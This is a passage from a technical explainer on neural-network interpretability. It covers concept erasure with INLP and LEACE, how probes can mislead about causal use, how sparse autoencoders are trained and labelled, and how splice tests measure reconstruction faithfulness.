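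The repetition is necessary because the probe's weights give a reading direction, and projecting out a reading direction usually doesn't remove the whole feature. In the earlier example, the activation is $f \cdot (1, 0) + g \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$, where $f$ is the labelled property and $g$ is an independent distractor. The perfect reading direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, −0.6). The first projection leaves only the value along (0.6, 0.8), which is $0.6f + g$. This value averages 0 without the property and 0.6 with it, so a linear readout can still beat a constant guess. A second projection removes this trace of $f$, but it also removes the only direction left. That erases $g$, so any later computation that relied on $g$ would fail.

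Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, Google's language model with 768-dimensional activations. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its normal accuracy was about 94%, because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
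|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest cases of a property that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use. Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would score about 59%, but removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt word prediction, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

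The 87-point drop in the first row is much less informative than it looks, because INLP removed nominally 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also ran a second control, in which they gave the network the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. They concluded that INLP had also removed unrelated information.

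The kind of error BERT makes is better evidence than the size of the drop in accuracy. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. It guessed words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of "and" and "of". Losing grammatical category would explain these results, but it's hard to see why general damage would cause them.

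### Removing a property with one projection

INLP does more damage than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for the usual convex losses, including squared error and logistic loss. Equal averages are enough because a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation. When the class averages are equal, every class therefore has the same average score, and guessing that score every time does at least as well as the probe.

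One therefore only has to equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the way of doing so that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a property with two values, its formula simplifies to

$$r(a) = a - \frac{w \cdot (a - \bar{a})}{w \cdot d}\, d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, $d$ is the difference of class means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. LEACE measures the property along the least-squares reading direction $w$ and subtracts it along the writing direction $d$. In the example with $f$ and $g$, the weights (1, −0.75) recover $f$ and the difference of means is (1, 0), so

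$$r(a) = a - (f - 0.5)(1, 0) = (0.5, 0) + g \cdot (0.6, 0.8).$$

The property is gone and the distractor is untouched, whereas complete removal with INLP would have destroyed both.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags somewhat decodable, while LEACE erased them by removing 17. Removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had already found that layer 11 mattered most for visible words after they subtracted the effect of removing random directions. This suggests that the peak at layer 6 came largely from INLP's damage to other information.

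Because LEACE changes activations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. They fit and apply the erasers one layer at a time, in order, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. In Llama 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing equally many random dimensions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between neurons raised the loss to 3.24, so an experimenter using only that method would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech.

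LEACE's figures may also be overestimates. Three of the four scrubbed models from Pythia, a family of open language models, had a higher loss than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should still beat that baseline, so the edits probably also pushed activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on.

### Null results and positive results

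Suppose a network stores two copies of a property, each 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron fires when their sum exceeds 0.5. If an experimenter deletes only one copy, the sum is still 1 when the property is present, so the output doesn't change. The experimenter has to delete both copies to see that the network uses the property. INLP and LEACE would remove both if they were in the same activation, but they don't remove copies at other positions or copies stored in a nonlinear form.

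The results on BERT suggest that this happens in practice. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The network had rebuilt most of the property from what was left. Testing too late a layer can also produce a null result. Removing phrase boundaries from the final layer had no effect, but removing them from middle layers made BERT less accurate at guessing hidden words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network processes boundaries early and no longer needs them at the end.

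LEACE can miss a property that the network stores nonlinearly. In the simplified Othello network, disc colour is the product of two stored quantities, and the average activation is the same for black and white discs, so LEACE would leave every activation unchanged. The test would then show no effect even if the network relied heavily on colour. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can retain information after LEACE. Two classes can have the same average score while one tends to rank higher, for example when a few extreme values balance many moderate ones.

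Positive results have a different problem. Go back to the example with $f$ and $g$, but let them have a correlation of 0.5, and suppose that the output depends on $g$ alone. The difference of means is now (1.6, 0.8), so LEACE gives

$$r(a) = (0.5, 0) + (g - f + 0.5) \cdot (0.6, 0.8).$$

The intervention has lowered $g$ by 0.5 wherever the property is present and raised it by 0.5 elsewhere. This changes the output, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network uses $f$. LEACE can't avoid this, because $g$ predicts $f$, and leaving $g$ unchanged would leave $f$ linearly decodable. A random control doesn't help either, since random directions have no special connection to $g$.

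A drop larger than the random control therefore shows that the output depends on something linearly related to the property at that layer, which could be the property itself or anything correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues make the same point and warn against a simple causal reading of their results. If there is no drop, the output doesn't depend on the linearly decodable information about the property at that layer, at least on the inputs tested.

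Probes can also find information that the network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations while it ran. The adjustments made little difference to its predictions overall but improved them on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. That specific improvement is hard to explain as a side effect of disrupting the activations.

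### Causes that a probe misses

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found the mismatch in the other direction in a vision transformer. Such a network divides an image into patches and processes one activation per patch, plus one for an extra position called the CLS token, which provides the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. They then fitted linear probes for the count at every layer. They also patched activations, which means copying an activation from a run on one image into a run on another.

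In one pair of images, the first contained objects A and B and the second contained only A. Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer activation at object A from the first run into the second. The predicted count changed from 1 to 2, although A was in both images and they had changed nothing else. Copying in the other direction changed the prediction from 2 to 1. Yet probes on object patches in the middle layers predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the same patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying activations there had no effect. Probes on the CLS token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the prediction only in the final layers.

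Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that attention in the middle layers is still moving evidence about the count from the object patches to the CLS token. Any copy of the count already in the CLS token matters little at that stage because later layers keep updating it. By the final layers, the transfer is over, and the object patches contain an accurate count that no later step uses.

The finding that the network uses something a probe can't decode is the weaker of the two. Patching replaces a whole activation, so it doesn't show that the network uses a count stored along some direction. The activation at object A might contain only a rough sign that other objects are present. Further tests with three or four objects fit this reading, since copying one object's activation moved the prediction only part of the way to the correct total. The probes also had only about 750 training images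 from which to learn ten classes in a 768-dimensional space. All the results come from one trained network, and Huang and Chang checked the patching on 20 pairs of images.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for single directions in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. At layer 8, intervening along a difference-of-means direction had an effect 38 standard deviations above the average for 100 random directions of equal size. But the same direction scored only 54.0% at detecting which of two kinds of puzzle the model was working on, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Random directions did so well because the puzzles' wording differs so much that almost any direction separates the two kinds. Ranking directions by how well they decode the task would therefore have put the one with the strongest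 effect near the bottom.

### How least squares can pick an inert direction

In the cases so far, the network didn't use the information, or the researcher probed the wrong place. A probe can also fail because of how it was fitted, even when the network uses the property at the probed layer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how this happens with regression probes, which predict a number such as a year of birth.

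They describe the activations in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let $z_j$ be the value of the $j$-th activation along one component and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. Because the components are uncorrelated, the ridge regression problem splits into a separate problem for each one, which is to choose the weight $w$ that minimises

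$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j (w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Solving for $w$ and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j f_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

Here, cov is the covariance between the component and the target in the sample, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. This $\lambda$ is $n$ times the one used earlier for ridge regression because the errors here are summed, not averaged.

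Least squares can give a large weight to a component that hardly varies, even if the component has nothing to do with the target. In a sample of size $n$, the covariance between an unrelated component and the target is typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are their standard deviations. Least squares divides this covariance by $\sigma_v^2$, so the typical weight is $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ shrinks.

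Suppose $n = 8000$, the target has standard deviation 1, and the penalty is $\lambda = 10{,}000$, so $\lambda/n = 1.25$. The network uses one component, which has variance 4 and covariance 0.8 with the target, and ignores another, which has standard deviation 0.01. The ignored component's covariance with the target arises by chance and is typically about 0.00011.

| Component | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
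|---|---|---|
| Used | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | 0.8 / 5.25 ≈ 0.15 |
| Unused | 0.00011 / 0.0001 ≈ 1.1 | 0.00011 / 1.2501 ≈ 0.00009 |

The least-squares direction is about 80 degrees away from the component that the network uses, while the ridge direction is almost the same as that component. This difference is hard to see from the probe's predictions, because the unused component's values are so small that it shifts a typical prediction by about 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the used one. An intervention makes it obvious, because copying the activation's value along the least-squares direction from one input to another transfers only about 3% of the difference in the used component.

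Each unrelated component appears to explain about 1/8,000 of the target's variance, so 4,000 of them together would appear to explain about half.

### The tests on Llama and a toy transformer

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born in the twentieth century. They fitted probes for the year of birth to the 4,096-dimensional activation at the end of the name in layer 8. They then copied the activation's value along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to a second person's, and recorded the decade the model predicted on average. Intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the first person's real decade of birth.

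Intervening along the least-squares direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge direction gave 7.1. Emneby and colleagues also trained a direction on the outcomes of such interventions, a method called distributed alignment search, which gave 6.4. These losses correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 3.7, 2.7 and 2.5 decades, so even the best direction gave only partial control. Ridge regression uses no interventions when it fits its weights, yet its direction was 26 degrees from the direction trained on interventions, compared with 85 degrees for the least-squares direction.

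The least-squares weights were spread over many components, which might have had an effect only in combination. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search on the 100 components with the largest weights and found no effective direction among them. They also checked that ridge regression wasn't simply picking out whatever varied most. The component with the highest variance varied about 6,700 times as much as the ridge direction, which gave that component little weight.

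An ordinary test on new data would have raised suspicion about the least-squares probe. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error rose from 0.27 to 0.28. The target has a variance of 1, so the least-squares probe still explained about 60% of the variance for people it had not been fitted on.

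Overfitting is a less plausible explanation for the results of the second test. The test used a four-layer transformer with 64 neurons per activation, trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities, and the correct prediction for any set of them, can be calculated exactly. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. They then used each probe to shift the represented probabilities and compared the network's output with the correct prediction. The intervention loss was 0.21 for least squares, 0.0020 for ridge and 0.0019 for the causally trained directions.

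The least-squares probe had a prediction error of 0.0004 on held-out sequences, about a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.005, but steering with it still had no effect. A researcher who chose the probe with the lower error on new data would therefore have picked the one that doesn't steer.

It's not clear what the least-squares probe picked up in this network. A single component held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight but had a variance of about $10^{-18}$, or a standard deviation of about $10^{-9}$. That is smaller than the rounding error for values of ordinary size in the 32-bit format that networks usually use. The component may therefore come more from rounding than from anything the network represents, and a solver that ignored directions of negligible variance would not have used it. Emneby and colleagues don't claim to know where the small covariances in this network come from. They searched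 the seven components with the largest weights for a combination that affected the output and found none.

Part of the failure comes from the difference between reading and writing directions. Multiplying a least-squares weight by its component's variance gives back the covariance, so the conversion proposed by Haufe and colleagues would turn the weights 0.2 and 1.1 in the worked example into 0.8 and 0.00011. As its penalty grows, ridge regression approaches the same direction. A least-squares probe that fails to steer may therefore still lead to a direction that works. But the largest penalty wasn't the best, because on both networks the intervention loss fell as the penalty increased and then rose again.

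*Pretty Linear Liars* is a workshop paper with two test cases, only one of them a language model. Its theory shows that least squares is prone to this failure, but not that ridge regression finds what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues also used causal data to choose the penalties, fitting ridge probes with about a dozen and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. They recommend this procedure, but it requires knowing what the output should be after an intervention, which is rarely possible outside cases like these. They don't report how well the Llama probe would have steered the model if they had chosen its penalty by accuracy on new data. The derivation also applies only to regression probes with numerical targets, and most probes used in practice are logistic classifiers.

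## How does a sparse autoencoder find directions?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels because it is trained to reconstruct the activations it receives. Training adjusts a dictionary of directions so that combining a few of them approximates each activation.

The idea of building each signal from a few entries in a learned dictionary comes from neuroscience. According to Barez and colleagues, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images this way in the 1990s and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. Older methods ran a separate search to choose the dictionary entries for each signal, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE's encoder chooses them in a single step. Two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues, established the method on small language models.

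### One activation, from input to reconstruction

An SAE consists of units called latents. Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$, which detects something in the activation, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which contributes to the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "latent" because earlier papers used "feature" both for these units and for whatever the network itself represents.

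For an activation $a$, the SAE computes

$$p_i = e_i \cdot (a - b) + c_i, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation and gives each latent a score $p_i$, called its pre-activation. The sparsifying step $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value $z_i$ by its latent's decoder vector, sums the results and adds $b$ back. There are usually many more latents than neurons, but only a few are active at once. The average number of active latents per activation is the SAE's L0.

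A small example has two neurons and three latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, as they did at the start of Lieberum and colleagues' training runs, and all offsets are zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then gives the pre-activations 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If the sparsifying step keeps only the largest, the decoder returns 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which equals the activation. Without that step, the decoder would add the contributions of all three latents and return (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation.

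The encoder and decoder vectors can become different during training, for the same reason that a probe's reading direction can differ from the writing direction. But when there are more latents than neurons, the encoder vectors alone can't remove all the interference, so the sparsifying step has to remove the rest. An SAE's "directions" usually means its decoder vectors.

### The loss, term by term

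The original SAEs used a ReLU as the sparsifying step and minimised the average over a dataset of

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' values, and the researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$.

In the example, the first term alone can't determine which latents to use, because setting the first two latents to 1.2 and 1.6 rebuilds the activation perfectly, and so does setting the third to 2. The values add up to 2.8 with two latents and 2 with one, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the losses are 1.12 and 0.8, and training favours the solution with one latent. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a tiny change in the weights almost never changes that number. Its slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

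Training can lower the L1 penalty by lengthening the decoder vectors, without switching off any latents. If the third decoder vector doubles in length to (1.2, 1.6), its latent needs a value of only 1, which halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeated doubling would drive the penalty towards zero. Researchers therefore hold every decoder vector at length 1, and Lieberum and colleagues did so by rescaling the vectors after each training step. They penalised the number of active latents, which longer vectors don't reduce, but a fixed length also makes the values of different latents comparable.

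The reconstruction error determines where the decoder vectors point. Its gradient with respect to $d_i$ is $-2 z_i (a - \hat{a})$, so each training step pulls the decoder vectors of active latents towards the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed. Suppose the third latent's encoder and decoder vectors both start at (0.8, 0.6), 16 degrees from (0.6, 0.8). The latent is still the most active of the three, at 1.92, and the error $a - \hat{a}$ is about (−0.34, 0.45). One step with a learning rate of 0.1, followed by rescaling, moves the decoder vector to (0.66, 0.75), 4 degrees from (0.6, 0.8).

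Over a whole dataset, the updates to a latent's decoder vector cancel out when the vector points along the average of $z_i r_i$, where $z_i$ is how strongly the latent fires on example $i$ and $r_i$ is the activation minus the offset and the contributions of all other latents. This weighted average resembles a probe's difference of means, except that the latent's firing replaces the labels. Because the firing also depends on the directions, training can produce different dictionaries, whereas a penalised linear probe has a single best solution.

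### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty also makes the latents' values too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If an activation equals $s$ times $d_i$ and only latent $i$ fires, the loss is $(s - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$, which is smallest at $z_i = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $s = 2$, the best value is 1.8, which is 0.2 too small. The gap is the same for any larger $s$.

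A ReLU adds a second problem because the same numbers determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. In the example, the second latent has a pre-activation of 1.6 even though the activation lies entirely along the third direction. An offset $c_2$ of −1.6 keeps the latent's output at zero. But when an activation lies along (0, 1) with strength 3, the same offset makes the latent output 1.4 instead of 3. Larger encoder weights can correct the output at one strength but not at all strengths. Gated SAEs, introduced in 2024, use one set of weights to determine whether a latent fires and another to determine its value.

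TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. They don't need the penalty, so they avoid the shrinkage it causes and there is no $\lambda$ to tune. Gao and colleagues used TopK in 2024 to train SAEs on GPT-4. But TopK gives every activation the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by keeping the largest $Bk$ values across a batch of $B$ activations. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and passes the pre-activation on unchanged if it exceeds that threshold.

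Suppose activation A has the pre-activations 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and activation B has 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.1.

| Rule | Kept for A | Kept for B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 5, 0.3 | 3, 2.5 |
| BatchTopK with $k = 2$, A and B in one batch | 5 | 3, 2.5, 2 |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 | 5 | 3, 2.5, 2 |

TopK keeps an unneeded latent for A and drops a substantial one from B. BatchTopK avoids both errors here, but the latents it keeps for one activation depend on the other activations in the batch. If A shared its batch with an activation whose pre-activations were 6, 5.5, 5.2 and 5.1, BatchTopK would keep nothing for A. After training, researchers therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which changes the SAE's behaviour. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured the change on cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the MLPs of many layers at once. Switching from the batch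 rule to thresholds reduced the average number of active latents from 360 to 289 and raised the unexplained variance from 26.98% to 29.04%.

JumpReLU uses the same thresholds during and after training, but they are hard to learn because its loss penalises the number of active latents, and the slope of that count is again zero almost everywhere. The usual workaround is a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope in a narrow band around each threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide band gives good sparsity but worse reconstructions, while a very narrow one makes the gradient too noisy to train the thresholds, so the SAE doesn't become sparse.

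The researcher also can't set L0 directly. To control it, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the penalty

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{T} (n - T)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of active latents and $T$ is the target. They added a second penalty on latents that fire too often, which can eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of inputs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, JumpReLU missed its target even with the quadratic penalty. It ended with 452 active latents and 32.17% of the variance unexplained, worse than ordinary TopK with 360 latents and 27.64%. This was one comparison on cross-layer transcoders, and Lieberum and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives for SAEs.

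Better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 200 SAEs by seven methods and scored them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller portions of the dictionary must also rebuild the activation alone, were slightly worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a dictionary with unlimited entries could rebuild every activation perfectly, using just one latent for each, without explaining anything.

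### Dead latents

A latent that never fires has $z_i = 0$ on every input, so its encoder and decoder vectors get no gradient from the reconstruction loss and don't change. According to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE are dead in this way. A latent can die because its initial encoder vector points where there are few activations, because a strong sparsity penalty pushes its activation to zero early in training, or because other latents have already captured the common patterns.

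*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks at another cause of dead latents: neurons whose values are large on every input and hardly vary. If such a neuron always has a value near 100, an encoder weight of −0.1 on it lowers the latent's pre-activation by about 10. Unless an offset compensates, the latent is unlikely to fire.

Researchers can prevent some deaths by increasing the sparsity penalty gradually, which McDougall and colleagues did over the first 50,000 training steps. They can also resample dead latents, which means restarting them from activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. TopK SAEs usually rely on an auxiliary loss. On each activation, it takes a fixed number of dead latents with the largest pre-activations, a set $D$, and uses them to rebuild the error left by the main reconstruction:

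$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \Big\lVert (a - \hat{a}) - \sum_{i \in D} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

Here the latents in $D$ keep their values even though the main sparsifying step would have set them to zero, so they receive a gradient again. For example, if the live latents rebuild (1.2, 1.6) as (1.2, 0), the error is (0, 1.6), and the auxiliary loss pulls dead latents towards (0, 1). *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as dead after 256,000 examples without firing and gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the same weight and reports a negligible number of dead latents at the end of training in almost all of its SAEs. However, a latent can fire regularly without matching any feature.

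### Published dictionaries

Training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use published ones. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025 for all sizes of its Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026 and covers seven Alibaba models.

SAEs also exist for the newer Gemma 4. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers every layer of the 31-billion-parameter version, but it is one person's release without peer review, and only 50 latents per layer have labels. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE for the same model, and the SAE's catalogue name indicates layer 30. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their labels, also lists SAEs for Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

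| Source | Models | Layers | Latents per SAE | Target or fixed L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Four per model | 16k to 1M | 10, 50, 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | All | 32k to 80k | 50, 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All | 32k, 128k | 50, 100 |
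| Kruger | Gemma-4-31B | All 60 | 43,008 | 64 |
| Chanin | Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 131k | Not listed |

McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. They trained dictionaries with a million latents only on the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* covers the residual stream alone.

### How latents get labels

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run the network on a large collection of text and gather the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. They give these passages to a language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "names of French cities".

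To score a label, Karvonen and colleagues collect new passages that activate the latent at various strengths and mix them with random passages. Using only the label, a language model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. Including weak activations matters because a latent may fire strongly on French cities and weakly on European place names in general, and a label based on the strongest examples would then be too narrow. McDougall and colleagues use a similar test, but when the model writes the label, they also give it passages that don't activate the latent. In their SAEs, latents that fire often scored slightly lower.

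Labels that are too broad can still score well when the test compares active passages with random ones. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus 1% of the others. On a test that is half active and half random passages, a perfect judge scores about 99.5%. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the label fits 1,099, and the latent fires on only 100 of those, or about 9%. Control passages that nearly fit the label would reveal that it is too broad.

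High scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Karvonen and colleagues note that automatic scores often fail to distinguish between kinds of SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Heap and colleagues obtained plausible labels in 2025 from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. The test also concerns only when a latent fires, so a latent can score perfectly without affecting the network's output.

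### What the loss rewards

The SAE's loss depends on the activation, its reconstruction and the latents' values. It is low when the SAE accurately reconstructs the activations of a particular dataset using few latents. Like a probe's loss, it does not depend on the network's later layers.

An SAE can drop a feature that the network depends on. Suppose a network represents two equally common properties in directions at right angles to each other. It writes the first with strength 3 but never uses it, and writes the second with strength 0.3 and depends on it. Omitting the first adds 9 to the squared error each time it occurs, and omitting the second adds 0.09. If each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, the loss is lowest when the SAE encodes only the first property.

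The loss can also favour merging two features. If the directions for two properties are at right angles and the properties always occur together, each with strength 1, two separate latents have values that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions reconstructs the activation just as well with a value of only 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of latents therefore favour the merged latent, even if later layers use the two properties for different purposes.

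A few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are exceptions, because McDougall and colleagues briefly trained them further with a loss that also included the change in the network's output.

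## How much of the computation survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation?

Researchers use a splice test to check whether a network's later layers can still function when given an SAE's reconstructions. They run the network up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation at every position with its reconstruction, and then run the remaining layers. They measure output faithfulness by comparing the result with the network's normal output.

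### Variance, loss and loss recovered

The simplest score needs no splice. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\frac{\sum_j \lVert a_j - \hat{a}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert a_j - \bar{a} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a module that always returns the average. A low value can hide serious damage. In the earlier example, an SAE that kept only the strong but unused property would leave just 1% of the variance unexplained while removing everything the network needs. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a preliminary research log, reports a similar mismatch in practice. At a fixed sparsity, the variance explained in middle layers looked better across scale while the spliced networks behaved worse.

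The increase in next-token loss measures the damage directly. At each position, the loss is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token (word or word fragment) that came next. Lieberum and colleagues use the average increase in this loss as their main measure and the unexplained variance as a secondary one.

Many papers instead give the loss recovered, which compares the splice with a much cruder intervention. In the version that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby use in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), it is

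$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.2 and the zero-ablated loss is 10. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/7, or 97%. Yet the network is worse by 0.2 nats per token, which means that the correct token gets on average only 82% of its former probability. The score looks good because the comparison is so easy. A loss of 10 is close to the 10.8 nats that GPT-2 would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Halving the damage to 0.1 nats would raise the score only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

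In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced an SAE into layer 12 of Gemma-2B, keeping the 64 largest latents for each activation. The loss, in a smoothed form explained below, rose by 0.33 nats. If zeroing the activation had left the network guessing uniformly, the loss recovered would have been 96%. But accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, fell from 54.7% to 45.5%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the network lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

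The loss can also miss changes altogether, because it depends only on the correct token. Suppose the original network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.1, and the spliced network swaps the last two. The loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole list of predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

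$P$ contains the original probabilities and $Q$ the spliced ones. The divergence between them is 0.42 nats in the example, and it is zero only when the two lists are identical.

All these scores depend on the test text. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs raised the loss least on mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. The reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and then rose quickly, so very short test passages make an SAE look better.

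### Why residual-stream and MLP scores are not comparable

Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries information from all earlier layers to later ones, while a single MLP adds only a little to it.

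Suppose the residual stream has a total variance of 100, one MLP's output has a variance of 4, and an SAE at each site leaves 20% of that site's variance unexplained. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction introduces an average squared error of 20, while replacing the MLP output introduces 0.8 and leaves everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream intact.

Loss recovered doesn't make SAEs at different places in a network comparable either, because the effect of zeroing an activation also depends on the place. Suppose zeroing this MLP's output raises the loss from 3.0 to only 3.3, and splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.05. The loss recovered is then 83%. The residual-stream SAE in the earlier example scores 97%, even though it raises the loss four times as much. The MLP SAE has the smaller loss increase only because it had much less to replace. A fair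 comparison therefore needs SAEs for the same place in the same network, tested on the same text.

### What the error is made of

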